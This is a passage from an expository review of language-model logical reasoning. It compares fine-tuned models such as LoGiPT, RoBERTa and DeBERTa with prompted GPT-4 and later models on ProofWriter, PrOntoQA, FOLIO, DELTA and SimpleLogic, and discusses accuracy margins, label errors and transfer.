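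The test used 600 questions from the open-world ProofWriter set, with depths up to five and equal numbers of true, false and unknown answers. GPT-4 scored 52.67% when it gave only an answer, 68.11% with a chain of thought and 79.66% when it translated the questions for the solver. The solver's advantage over chain of thought grew with depth, as one would expect, because translating a five-hop puzzle isn't much harder than translating a one-hop puzzle. The solver also raised GPT-4's score from 70.58% to 78.92% on FOLIO, a set of expert-written problems.

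On PrOntoQA, GPT-4 did worse with the solver (83.20%) than with a chain of thought (98.79%). Every translation ran without an error, so about one in six must have been grammatical but wrong in meaning. Pan and colleagues had added a step in which the model corrects its translation using the solver's error messages, but it couldn't help here because there were none.

### LoGiPT

In *Language Models can be Logical Solvers*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2023) started from the weakness in the translation step, which is much worse in small models. When Vicuna-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, translated ProofWriter puzzles, only 17% of its translations ran. They trained small models to do the solver's work themselves, rather than to translate better, and called the result LoGiPT.

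A solver normally returns only an answer, with no steps for a model to imitate. Feng and colleagues therefore changed Pyke's source code so that the program prints each rule it uses, each value it assigns to a variable, each new fact, each failed attempt and, at the end, everything it has derived. GPT-4 translated the training puzzles into Pyke's language, and the researchers discarded every translation that wouldn't run. This left 41,433 training examples from ProofWriter and 15,940 from PrOntoQA.

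Each example is a conversation of four messages. The first gives instructions, facts and rules, but not the statement to judge. In the second, which the model learns to write, the text is translated into formulas and the solver's log is followed step by step. For Nora's puzzle, the reply would show the solver using Rule A, setting the variable *x* to Nora and obtaining Kind(Nora, True), then continue through the other rules until it had listed every new fact. The third message gives the statement, and in the fourth the model compares it with the list and chooses true, false or unknown. Feng and colleagues held the statement back because some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, and the only way to establish this is to derive everything that follows from the facts and rules.

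They fine-tuned three open models with 13 billion parameters each: Vicuna and two versions of CodeLlama, a Meta model trained on program code. Training took 12 hours on eight graphics processors. They tested the models on the same questions as Pan and colleagues and took the GPT-4 scores from that work.

| System | ProofWriter (%) | PrOntoQA (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | 33.33 | 50.00 |
| GPT-4, answer only | 52.67 | 77.40 |
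| GPT-4, chain of thought | 68.11 | 98.79 |
| GPT-4 with a solver (Logic-LM) | 79.66 | 83.20 |
| Vicuna-13B, prompted with chain of thought | 41.50 | 37.40 |
| CodeLlama-13B base, prompted with chain of thought | 36.00 | 50.00 |
| LoGiPT from Vicuna-13B | 81.17 | 96.40 |
| LoGiPT from CodeLlama-13B base | 89.50 | 95.60 |
| LoGiPT from CodeLlama-13B Instruct | 81.67 | 96.20 |

On ProofWriter, the best LoGiPT model beat GPT-4 with a chain of thought by 21 points, far more than chance could produce with 600 questions, and beat GPT-4 with a solver by 10 points. The other two LoGiPT models beat GPT-4 with a solver by only one or two points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

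The table also compares models before and after training, which shows the effect of training more clearly than the comparison with GPT-4. Vicuna-13B's ProofWriter score rose from 41.50% when prompted to 81.17% after training. It wrote out its steps in both cases and its size didn't change, so most of this gain must come from the training. The CodeLlama gain is larger but harder to interpret, because the base version often failed to follow the examples or give an answer when prompted.

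The form of the steps mattered a lot. When Feng and colleagues replaced the formulas in the solver's log with ordinary sentences, so that Green('Charlie', True) became "Charlie is green", the best model fell from 89.50% to 52.33% and the other two to 66.33%. Formulas are more uniform than sentences, which may make it easier for a model to copy a fact exactly and match it with a rule later. Smaller changes had no consistent effect. Leaving out the lines where the solver clears a variable raised the best model to 93.33% but lowered the other two slightly. These inconsistent results suggest that differences of a few points between versions of LoGiPT don't mean much.

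### Why GPT-4 won on PrOntoQA

The order reversed mainly because GPT-4's score changed. GPT-4 with a chain of thought scored 31 points lower on ProofWriter than on PrOntoQA, while the CodeLlama base version of LoGiPT scored only six points lower. Neither Pan and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues tested why ProofWriter was so much harder for GPT-4, but the design of the two datasets suggests an answer.

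A third of the ProofWriter questions have the answer "unknown", and PrOntoQA has none. Kazemi and colleagues point out that there is no natural chain of thought for an unknown statement. A proof can stop once it reaches the statement, but showing that no proof exists requires checking everything that could lead to one. In their tests, PaLM with chain of thought did well on ProofWriter, even at depth five, once they had removed the unknown questions. LoGiPT is trained to list every conclusion first, so unknown questions require no special skill. A model that got every true and false question right and every unknown question wrong would score 66.7% on ProofWriter, close to GPT-4's 68.11%. Many other patterns of errors would give the same total, though, and GPT-4's real errors were probably more mixed.

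The rules differ too. In PrOntoQA, each rule has one condition, and the categories form a single line of at most ten, apart from the added distractors. ProofWriter has negated facts and conclusions, and some of its rules need two facts at once, like Nora's Rule C. These features add to the combinations a chain of thought might have to consider. GPT-4 had evidently overcome the planning problem that Saparov and He saw in its predecessor a year earlier, at least for puzzles as simple as PrOntoQA's.

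LoGiPT learned from GPT-4's translations, and the only filter was whether they ran. On the PrOntoQA test, all of GPT-4's translations ran but about a sixth gave wrong answers, so the training examples probably contained similar mistakes. LoGiPT can't have copied all of them, since it scored 13 points higher than GPT-4 with the solver, but they may account for some of the questions it got wrong. It scored only 2.4 points lower than GPT-4 with a chain of thought. Nearly all of the PrOntoQA scores are multiples of 0.2, which suggests a test of 500 questions. If so, the 2.4-point gap is about 12 questions.

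LoGiPT had a big advantage in this comparison because its training puzzles came from the same generators as the test puzzles, while GPT-4 saw at most five examples. The LoGiPT scores in the table also come from separate models for each dataset. When Feng and colleagues trained one model on both, the PrOntoQA scores dropped to between 87% and 91% and the ProofWriter scores fell by about two points. They traced part of the problem to phrasing, since PrOntoQA mostly writes rules as "Every A is B" and ProofWriter as "If someone is A, then they are B". When they mixed the two styles in training, the CodeLlama models improved on ProofWriter, but one of them fell to 77.8% on PrOntoQA. GPT-4 handles both styles with prompting alone.

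LoGiPT also scores lower on ProofWriter than an earlier fine-tuned model. Tafjord and colleagues' step-by-step T5, slightly smaller and three years older, answered at least 98.8% of the open-world questions correctly at every depth, and 99.9% of those with the answer "unknown". They used the full test set instead of the sample of 600, but sampling should not lower T5's score to LoGiPT's 89.50%. T5 had the advantage of learning from the generator's own proofs, which contain no translation errors.

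Prompted models can probably do better on ProofWriter now than GPT-4's 68.11% from 2023. Reasoning models write much longer chains, so they can list what follows from the facts before they decide that something is unknown. But neither dataset is very useful for comparing newer models, because a fine-tuned T5 was already near 99% on ProofWriter in 2020, and a prompted GPT-4 was near 99% on PrOntoQA in 2023.

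## FOLIO: the same test for fine-tuned and prompted models

In ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, a program writes the sentences from templates. For *FOLIO*, Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2022) had people write the problems and gave the same test questions to fine-tuned and prompted models. The dataset has 487 short stories, each a list of premises with about three conclusions to judge as true, false or unknown. The current version has 1,001 conclusions for training, 203 for validation (checking a model during development) and 226 for testing. No story appears in more than one of these sets.

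The writers were computer science students and researchers. They wrote every sentence in both English and first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not". A logic engine then checked that each label followed from the formulas. The English is more varied than in ProofWriter, with a vocabulary of 4,351 words compared with 101.

Writers made up 304 of the stories after reading random Wikipedia pages. In one, Tom is a wild turkey, there are six types of wild turkey, and Tom doesn't belong to five of them, so he must belong to the sixth. For the other 183, a program linked several syllogisms, such as "All M are P, all S are M, so all S are P", using the conclusion of one as a premise of the next. Writers then replaced the letters with people and things from everyday life. Most conclusions in the Wikipedia stories need one to five premises, and most in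 the syllogism stories need five to eight.

One of the template stories, slightly reworded, goes like this.

> 1. Some employees who manage their time well don't exercise every week.
>
> 2. All employees who manage their time well are efficient.
>
> 3. All efficient employees outperform others.
>
> 4. All employees who outperform others have better chances of promotion.
>
> 5. James doesn't have better chances of promotion.
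>
> Conclusion to judge: James exercises every week and manages his time well.

Premises 4 and 5 imply that James doesn't outperform others. It follows from premise 3 that he isn't efficient, and from premise 2 that he doesn't manage his time well. The conclusion is therefore false whether or not he exercises. Premise 1 is a distractor, and the premises don't determine whether James exercises, so "James exercises every week" on its own is unknown.

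The fine-tuned RoBERTa got both of these right, while GPT-4 answered "unknown" to both. A strict reader could defend GPT-4, because the story never states that James is an employee.

### Scores on the whole test

The table gives the main results from the current version of the FOLIO paper. Flan-T5-Large is a 783-million-parameter T5 that Google also trained to follow instructions. The last column gives the range within which chance alone could move the score, 19 times out of 20.

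| System | Accuracy (%) | Margin (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always answering "true" | 38.5 | |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 62.1 | ±6.3 |
| GPT-4, eight examples | 64.2 | ±6.3 |
| Flan-T5-Large, fine-tuned | about 66 | ±6.2 |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 68.9 | ±6.0 |
| GPT-4 with a solver (Logic-LM) | 78.1 | ±5.4 |
| Human experts | 96 | ±2.6 |

The margins come from the standard formula for a proportion. If a model's true accuracy is *p* and it answers *n* independent questions, its score has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.64 and *n* = 226, the standard error is 0.032, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of 6.3 points.

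Flan-T5 got about 149 questions right, GPT-4 with eight examples got 145, and RoBERTa got 141. GPT-4 with chain-of-thought prompting was about seven questions, or three points, ahead of Flan-T5. The margin of error on the difference between two scores is nearly nine points, so that lead doesn't show which approach is better. Confirming a lead that small would take about 2,000 independent questions, which is more than FOLIO contains.

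This calculation is rough for two reasons. The models answered the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise if they tend to fail on the same ones. But the questions come in groups of about three per story, and a model that misreads a story may get all three wrong, so the 226 questions carry less information than 226 independent ones would.

GPT-4 with a solver beats Flan-T5 by 12 points, a lead large enough to be meaningful. The result is consistent with the 78.92% that Pan and colleagues measured.

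The first version of the paper, from 2022, had a different winner, RoBERTa-large, which scored 62.1%. Codex scored 56.0% and GPT-3 about 52%, both with eight examples. An older 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 43.4%, and Meta's 13-billion-parameter OPT scored 30.8%, below chance. The winner changed in the later version because the prompted model was different. RoBERTa's score is the same in both versions, and it matches 141 correct answers out of the 227 test questions of 2022, so Han and colleagues probably didn't run it again.

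### Wikipedia stories and template stories

Scores differ greatly between the two kinds of story, which the overall scores don't show. This table combines results from both versions of the paper. In the last two rows, the language model only translates the story into logic, and the engine works out the answers.

| System | Wikipedia stories (%) | Template stories (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 60.7 | 63.5 |
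| GPT-3, eight examples | 61.9 | 42.7 |
| Codex, eight examples | 64.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-4, eight examples | 75.4 | 53.1 |
| GPT-3, translating for the engine | 41.6 | 52.0 |
| Codex, translating for the engine | 50.7 | 59.0 |

GPT-4 beat RoBERTa by 15 points on the Wikipedia stories and lost to it by 10 on the template stories. Each half has about 113 test questions, so each score has a margin of error of eight or nine points. Calculated as before, the margin for the difference between the models is 12 points on the Wikipedia stories and 13 on the template stories. GPT-4's lead is larger than its margin, but RoBERTa's is not. The evidence is stronger for the 25-point swing in the gap between the models, which has a margin of about 17. Two earlier prompted models also did much worse on the template stories, so the swing is less likely to be due to chance.

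Han and colleagues think the template stories are too complex for prompted models, which may also have seen text like the Wikipedia stories in training. They suggest that RoBERTa learned some of the templates' logical patterns during fine-tuning. In the 2022 results, GPT-3 and Codex were much more accurate on conclusions that needed one to four premises than on those that needed five to eight. RoBERTa's accuracy fell only slightly, which the researchers attribute to its training on equally long chains.

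Other results in the paper support the first part of this. If prompted models fail because of long chains, then having an engine do the reasoning should help most on the template stories. With the engine, Codex gained about 11 points on those stories and lost about 14 on the Wikipedia stories, whose sentences are more varied and harder to translate. GPT-3 showed the same pattern.

GPT-4 also seems to have had little trouble understanding the English. When the prompt included the reference formula next to each sentence, its score rose from 64.16% to 65.21%, or about two more questions. With only the formulas, it scored 64.01%. Some of the formulas contain mistakes, which would make them less helpful, but a model that mainly struggled with wording should still have gained more.

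The idea that familiar text helped on the Wikipedia stories is harder to check. Background knowledge can also hurt in this kind of test. In one story, butterflies have thin antennae, moths aren't butterflies, and *Cerura vinula* is a moth. The story doesn't rule out other insects having thin antennae, so whether *Cerura vinula* has them is unknown. GPT-4 and RoBERTa both answered "true" to the conclusion that *Cerura vinula* doesn't have thin antennae. Both may have drawn an invalid inference, or GPT-4 may have relied on information about moths from its training data.

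The explanation for RoBERTa is the weakest part of the argument. Its scores on the two halves are only three points apart, which is evidence that it didn't do worse on templates, but not that it did better. Practice on long chains would explain that, but so would recognising templates, because Han and colleagues kept stories separate between training and test but didn't report doing the same for templates. A test on templates missing from the training data would distinguish between the two explanations.

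RoBERTa also had very little training data. FOLIO offers about 1,000 training questions, while Clark and colleagues' version of RoBERTa, which scored above 99% on their puzzles, had about 70,000. FOLIO's result therefore partly reflects how well fine-tuning works when people have to write the data.

All of the models were biased towards "true". GPT-4 scored 54.0% on conclusions that were false or unknown, which implies about 80% on the true ones. Fine-tuning scored higher on the false and unknown conclusions, at 61.9%.

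### Errors in the labels

FOLIO's labels are less reliable than a check by a logic engine suggests, because people write the formulas the engine works from, and those formulas can contain mistakes. Three audits have covered the validation set, which most later studies use because Han and colleagues didn't release the test set with the original data.

| Audit | What it checked | Wrong or doubtful labels |
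| --- | --- | --- |
| *LINC* (2023) | 204 conclusions, with a solver and by hand | 8 (3.9%) |
| Ni and colleagues (2026) | 203 conclusions, with a solver and language models | 1.5% |
| Brunello and colleagues (2026) | 202 conclusions, by hand and with a solver | 17 (8.4%) |

For *LINC* (2023), a system that pairs a language model with a solver, Olausson and colleagues dropped 22 of the 204 conclusions. In eight, the official label contradicted the official formulas. The other 14 had unbalanced brackets or a number of formulas that didn't match the number of sentences.

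Ni, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents*, ran a solver on the formulas and had language models repair any whose result disagreed with the label. They left 39 conclusions for people to review. This method may partly explain their low count, since the repairs continued until the formulas produced the expected label, which could hide a wrong label.

The highest count comes from *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026), in which two reviewers trained in logic checked each other's work and settled disagreements by discussion. They also found mistakes in the formulas for 42.5% of entries, though an entry can be a story of about six sentences, and one bad formula is enough to fail it. They judged 17.8% of entries ambiguous. In about 2% of cases, the official answer depends on background knowledge that the story doesn't state, much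 like the missing fact that James is an employee.

If 8.4% of the test labels were also wrong, about 19 questions would be mislabeled, more than the seven that separate Flan-T5 from GPT-4 with a chain of thought. The test set may have fewer errors than that, because people who reasoned perfectly would score no more than about 92% against such labels, and Han and colleagues' experts scored 96%. Or the experts may have read ambiguous sentences the same way the writers did. A model trained on FOLIO could also learn the writers' habits, which would give it a small advantage over a prompted model that has seen only a few examples.

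### Models of 2025 and 2026

Newer prompted models do better on FOLIO, but size alone doesn't explain the improvement. *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* (Cao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 78.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, without any further training. Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored 60.6%. The 18-point gap is probably mainly because Qwen3-8B's developers trained it to write long chains of thought. Its score is also level with that of GPT-4 plus a solver, though on a different set of about 200 questions.

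A solver still helped a 2025 model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ni and colleagues tested it on the cleaned validation set with no examples in the prompt. It scored 73.9% with a chain of thought and 86.7% when it wrote programs for a solver. Of the 26 extra correct answers, 20 were on false conclusions. With a chain of thought, Gemini got only 44% of false conclusions right, compared with 89% of true ones and 84% of unknown ones. GPT-4 made this kind of mistake with James, although Gemini's errors on false conclusions could have been of either type.

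Long chains have become less of a problem. *QMFOL* (2026) uses 2,880 generated logic problems that vary in depth and width. Between the smallest problems (5 on both settings) and the largest (20 on both), accuracy fell by nine points for Qwen3.5-27B and by 13 for the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2. Writing out the reasoning still matters, since GPT-5.4 scored only 60.3% on the whole set with its reasoning switched off. Because the problems are artificial, the results are better evidence about handling depth than about reading the kind of English in FOLIO.

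The evidence on fine-tuning is mixed. *Logical Phase Transitions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, before and after training on FOLIO. This isolates the effect of training, which comparing RoBERTa with GPT-4 can't do because the models themselves differ.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Before training on FOLIO (%) | After (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 60.8 | 61.3 |
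| Chain of thought | 66.2 | 63.7 |

The scores fit a test of 204 questions, so training led to one more correct answer without reasoning steps and five fewer with them. Both differences are too small to be meaningful with so few questions. The training was also very light, with one pass through the data and a weight update after every 48 examples, or about 21 updates for a set the size of FOLIO's. More training might have helped, or might have led the model to memorise the stories.

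Cao and colleagues got a small gain on FOLIO without training on any of its stories. They trained Qwen3-8B on a larger model's solutions to pure logic formulas, where the task is to find values that make the whole formula true. The best version scored 82.4%, answering about eight more questions correctly than the original model. But they trained 32 versions, using different kinds of puzzle and different methods, so the best one will look good partly by luck. Some versions did worse on FOLIO than the original model, one by 12 points.

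Small models do much worse as translators for a solver. Thatikonda, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on translations from ProofWriter and FOLIO. When a solver reasoned from their translations, the models scored 93% to 98% on ProofWriter and 30% to 41% on FOLIO, where guessing gets 33%. Between 30% and 45% of their FOLIO translations didn't run. FOLIO has few translations to learn from, and if its training set is like the part that Brunello and colleagues checked, many of those are wrong.

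## Description logic: a fine-tuned DeBERTa against GPT-4

FOLIO's training set is small because people had to write it, and none of its problems involve counting. DELTA, a dataset by Poulis and colleagues, adds counting phrases such as "at least three" and has 384,000 questions, all generated by a program. A DeBERTa trained on these questions easily beat GPT-4, but GPT-4 had to answer without writing any reasoning.

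### Concepts, roles and counting

Description logics are formal languages for defining the terms of a field and how they relate. They can express less than full first-order logic, but a solver is usually guaranteed to reach an answer. Their statements are about individuals (Bob), concepts, which are classes of things (kind people), and roles, which are relations between two things (likes). New concepts come from combining existing ones with "and", "or" and "not", or from restricting a role with "someone", "only", "at least three" or "at most two".

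One fact in DELTA's format is "Bob likes someone that likes only kind people". It puts Bob in the class of people who like at least one member of a second class, the people who like nobody unkind. Rules can be much harder to read. One begins "If someone loves at least three people that are smart or not orange", adds two more alternatives, and then concludes that such a person admires someone furry.

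### Generating the questions

The generator draws facts and rules at random at four levels of linguistic complexity. At the simplest level, rules have no "and" or "or", as in "Enthusiastic people support someone enthusiastic". At the hardest, one side of a rule can have three such connectives and up to four phrases like "someone" or "only", and a sentence can run to 62 words. A solver for description logic, called a reasoner, then lists what follows from each text.

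False questions either negate a statement that follows from the text or contradict the text less directly. For example, if Anne admires nobody, and everyone who admires nobody likes only quiet people, then "Anne likes someone who is not quiet" is false. An unknown question is a random statement that isn't on the reasoner's list and doesn't contradict the text.

The program kept a text only if the text allowed a true, a false and an unknown question at every depth up to a set limit. The limits were 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5, so one text at each limit gives 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 = 16 groups of three questions. With 2,000 texts for each limit at each of the four language levels, the total is 16 × 3 × 2,000 × 4 = 384,000 questions.

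Each text has true, false and unknown questions, so a model can't infer the answer from the text's length. The word "not" is also about equally common in true (52%), false (51%) and unknown (47%) questions. Question length is still a small clue, since false questions average 9.0 words and true ones 10.9.

### Scores at each depth

The fine-tuned model was DeBERTaV3-large, which has 304 million parameters and returns only "true", "false" or "unknown". After training on every depth and language level, it scored 99.7% on new questions. GPT-4 was tested only on the two simpler language levels, because longer texts wouldn't fit into its input along with nine solved examples. For a closer comparison, the table reports a DeBERTa trained and tested on those two levels.

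| Question | DeBERTa, fine-tuned (%) | GPT-4, nine examples (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown | 99.7 | 92 |
| Depth 0 | 100.0 | 89 |
| Depth 1 | 100.0 | 86 |
| Depth 2 | 99.5 | 77 |
| Depth 3 | 99.5 | 80 |
| Depth 4 | 99.0 | 83 |
| Depth 5 | 99.0 | 83 |

Each GPT-4 score comes from 100 questions, so chance could move it by up to about eight points. That is too little to explain DeBERTa's 16-point lead at depth five, but enough to explain why GPT-4 did worse at depth two than at depth five. Poulis and colleagues write that the GPT models struggle as depth increases. This is much truer of GPT-3.5, which fell from 84% at depth zero to 57% at depth five, than of GPT-4.

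Without examples, GPT-4 got 98% of the questions whose answer was "unknown" right but only 40% of the questions at depth five, so it probably answered "unknown" whenever it didn't see a proof immediately. Nine examples are too few to teach much logic, but they may have shown GPT-4 how readily to answer "true" or "false".

### Training on shallower questions

Poulis and colleagues also trained DeBERTa on shallower questions, using one, two, three or all four language levels, and tested it at depth five. The table combines these results with those from an earlier version of the paper, *Transformers in the Service of Description Logic-based Contexts* (Poulis, Tsalapati and Koubarakis, 2023).

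| Greatest depth in training | One level (%) | Two levels (%) | Three levels (%) | All four levels (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 42.9 | 66.0 | 63.4 | 76.5 |
| 2 | 67.2 | 53.5 | 51.0 | 83.5 |
| 3 | 97.5 | 96.5 | 98.0 | 98.5 |
| 5 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |

The main text reports the last column, where training to depth two already gives 83.5%. The other columns show that this figure is fragile. Training to depth three works in every column, as it did for Clark and colleagues' RoBERTa, although the logic here is much richer.

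The depth of the training questions seems to matter more than their number. A model trained on just 3,200 questions, all at depth three, scored about 97.8% at depths four and five.

### What the limit on GPT-4's replies may have cost it

Poulis and colleagues limited GPT-4's replies to three tokens to make them less wordy, which also kept it from writing out any reasoning steps. Such a restriction can change which model scores higher. On PrOntoQA, GPT-4 was 19 points behind the best LoGiPT model when Pan and colleagues prompted it for an answer alone, but slightly ahead on the same questions when they prompted it with a chain of thought. On ProofWriter, the chain of thought helped GPT-4 but still left it behind every LoGiPT model.

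Worked steps also helped later models. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested seven, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation*, and found that worked steps added an average of 16.6 points on PrOntoQA and 14.4 on ProofWriter. A gain of that size would have roughly closed GPT-4's 16-point gap at depth five of DELTA.

The gain could also have been much smaller. In the same tests, steps added only 5.4 points on FOLIO and 3.9 on the hardest part of ProverQA, Qi and colleagues' own dataset, where proofs take six to nine steps. Pan and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought suits problems that can be solved by working forward from the facts, and helps less when a solver has to consider cases or eliminate options. DELTA's "or" and "at most" probably require some reasoning of the second kind. Poulis and colleagues didn't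 test GPT-4 with longer replies or try a later model, citing limited resources.

Asking a model for a short answer doesn't have the same effect as forcing one. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, told 29 open models to show no working, but the models still answered at length about a third of the time. They also forced direct answers by writing the start of the reply themselves and cutting the reply off after 16 tokens. On competition mathematics, working in steps raised the score of Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off, by 2.7 points over requested short answers and 16.0 points over forced ones.

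DELTA limited replies to three tokens, so GPT-4 wrote out no reasoning in that test. It probably wrote out little in Pan and colleagues' answer-only tests, because their prompts included solved examples. In Ariel and colleagues' tests on school mathematics, five examples with bare answers cut the share of long replies from 43.7% to 4.0%. DELTA's test would be hard to repeat with the current flagship models of three leading developers, which no longer let users switch reasoning off.

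### Transfer to other questions

DeBERTa had an advantage because its test questions came from the same generator as its training data. Poulis and colleagues therefore tested the fully trained model on several other datasets without training it further.

| Test set | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Same generator, with "only" and "or" more frequent | 99.6 |
| Names, adjectives and verbs replaced by symbols | 95.3 |
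| Fuel-cell diagnostics | 94.0 |
| ProofWriter | 75.7 |
| Symbols in logicians' notation | 58.5 |

The fuel-cell questions are about diagnosing faults from sensor readings. The result is less impressive than it looks, because each of the three sample problems that Poulis and colleagues print has only one rule. In one of them, the official answer is "false", but the text doesn't mention a humidity sensor that the rule requires, so "unknown" seems better.

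On ProofWriter, the model correctly answered 95.2% of the true questions and 94.0% of the false ones, but only 50.8% of the unknown ones. Poulis and colleagues think the model may have learned to treat irrelevance as a sign of "unknown", a statistical cue that works only on DELTA. DELTA's unknown questions use words drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, so they often have nothing to do with the text, while ProofWriter's use words from the text. GPT-4 may have picked up on this cue too. The model's unweighted average over the three classes is still 80%, compared with 68.1% for GPT-4 with a chain of thought on Pan and colleagues' balanced sample. This comparison is only rough because the samples differ and DELTA shares some vocabulary with ProofWriter.

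The two tests with symbols separate the effect of vocabulary from that of sentence structure. One sentence in DELTA is "Maria supports less than one people that are confident or not persevering". The first test replaces only the vocabulary, giving "a4 R8 less than one people that are C2 or not C8", and the model's accuracy hardly fell. The second puts the whole sentence in logical notation, `(< 1 R8 . ((+ C2) or (not C8)))(a4)`, and accuracy fell to 58.5%.

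GPT-4 scored 65% in this notation after seeing nine examples, whereas DeBERTa had seen none. Without examples, GPT-4 scored 20% because it answered "unknown" to almost everything. Its lead with examples came from the easier questions. It was ahead by 20 points at depth zero and by 14 on questions whose answer was "unknown", while DeBERTa was ahead by 9 to 15 points at depths three to five.

### "Red and green" but not "red or green"

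Poulis and colleagues also wrote a few very simple questions by hand. When told that Anne is red and green, the model correctly answered that she is red and that she is green, but it answered "unknown" when asked whether she is red or green. It also answered "unknown" when asked whether anyone who is red and green is red or green.

The training labels may explain this. Infinitely many statements follow from any text, because adding "or" and any other claim to a true statement gives another true statement, so the reasoner's list can't contain them all. Under the procedure the researchers describe, a random statement that follows from the text but isn't on the list would be labelled "unknown". If that happened often, the fine-tuned model learned this mistake from its training data. GPT-4 would also have been marked wrong for some correct answers, but this could have lowered its score on the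 unknown questions by at most eight points, since it scored 92% on them.

Some of the model's other answers that were marked wrong may be correct. Poulis and colleagues report 24 correct answers out of 29, but the table in their earlier version lists 32 questions with nine wrong answers. Three of the nine involve counting. In one, Anne likes Bob, John and Alice, and the question is whether she likes more than two people. The official answer is "true", but the model answered "unknown". The reasoner belongs to a family that doesn't assume different names refer to different people, and without that assumption "unknown" is correct.

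Models that can write out their steps, rather than only return a label, can also transfer narrowly. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned such a model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Training on ProofWriter raised its score by 15 points on ProofWriter and 12 on PrOntoQA, both of which use sentences built from templates, but lowered it by 14 on FOLIO. Training on ProverQA, where a language model had written varied sentences around the generated logic, raised the score on all three by 5 to 9 points, so varied training data seems to help a lot.

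### Proofs over real ontologies

Description logic is mainly used to write ontologies, which are organised sets of definitions for a field. In *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*, Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026) tested eight prompted models on three ontologies covering clinical terms, genes and food. Their logic is simpler than DELTA's and has no "or", "not", "only" or counting. But the task is harder, because the model has to choose the statements it needs from a list, half of them irrelevant, and write a proof. A reasoner then checks the proof.

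On the clinical ontology, Snomed CT, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a complete and correct proof in about 78% of cases, counting replies in the wrong format as failures. Qwen3-32B did so in about 53%, and none of the other six models exceeded 11%. Scores on the other two ontologies were higher, with o4-mini at 98% and 89%.

The models did well on plain chains of any length, where each class is a subclass of the next, but much worse when the proof had to go through a role such as "affects". For example, if pneumonia affects the lung, the lung is an organ, and anything that affects an organ is an organ disease, then pneumonia is an organ disease. With a prompt that gave no examples or inference rules, o4-mini's success rate fell from about 74% to 17% on a set of 261 conclusions that rely heavily on such steps, and to about 35% when there were 20 irrelevant statements for every relevant one.

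When Yang and colleagues replaced the formulas with English sentences, o4-mini picked out the relevant statements about as well as before, so formal notation no longer seems to be the obstacle it was for GPT-4. They didn't fine-tune any model, so it isn't known whether training would help more with role-based proofs or with irrelevant statements.

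## SimpleLogic: whether near-perfect accuracy means the rules were learned

DeBERTa's near-perfect accuracy on DELTA fell to 75.7% on ProofWriter, but those datasets differ in vocabulary, grammar and logic, so the drop doesn't show whether the model had learned to apply rules. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) kept the words and the logic the same and changed only how they sampled the problems. A BERT model that was almost always right on one sample did little better than guessing on parts of another.

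### Puzzles about Alice

SimpleLogic is a class of problems that use about the simplest logic that still allows chains of inference. Each problem gives some facts about one person, Alice ("Alice is tender"), and some rules ("If quaint, then outrageous"), then asks whether another statement about her is true. Under the closed-world assumption, any statement that doesn't follow from the facts and rules is false, so the answer is always "true" or "false". The problems don't use "or", "not" or counting.

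Each problem uses 5 to 30 predicates, which are adjectives from a list of 150 and whose meanings don't matter. Each rule has one to three conditions and one conclusion, and a problem has at most four times as many rules as predicates, for a maximum of 120. Reasoning depth runs from 0 to 6. A false statement has no proof, so its depth is roughly how far a backward search from the statement must go before every possible proof has failed.

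A simple procedure called forward chaining solves any of these problems. It finds every rule whose conditions are all known facts, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears.

### A BERT with weights set by hand

Zhang and colleagues proved that BERT can carry out this procedure. They showed that, with suitable weights, a BERT with *n* layers solves every SimpleLogic problem that needs at most *n* − 2 steps. With the weights they constructed, the first layer puts the text into a standard form, each middle layer performs one round of forward chaining, and the last layer gives the answer.

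Here is a small problem in the same style.

> Facts: Alice is calm. Alice is neat.
>
> Rules: If calm, then brave. If brave and neat, then witty. If witty, then proud. If proud and shy, then loud.
>
> Statement to judge: Alice is proud.

| Layer | What it does | Predicates marked true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Puts the facts and rules into standard form | calm, neat |
| 2 | First round of forward chaining | calm, neat, brave |
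| 3 | Second round | calm, neat, brave, witty |
| 4 | Third round | calm, neat, brave, witty, proud |
| 5 | Checks the mark on "proud" | answer: true |

The proof takes three steps, so five layers are enough. "Loud" never gets a mark, because nothing proves that Alice is shy.

Each round uses both parts of a BERT layer. The attention part lets every position in the text collect information from the others, and the feed-forward part then does a small calculation at each position. The hand-set weights store each rule with a truth mark for every condition and for the conclusion. Rules with fewer than three conditions get extra ones that are always true. During attention, each condition looks for a matching conclusion elsewhere in the problem and copies its mark. The copy is slightly inexact, giving at least 0.8 for a proved predicate and at most 0.2 for an unproved one. The feed-forward part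 adds the three marks to get a sum *s* and computes

10 × [max(0, *s* − 2.3) − max(0, *s* − 2.4)]

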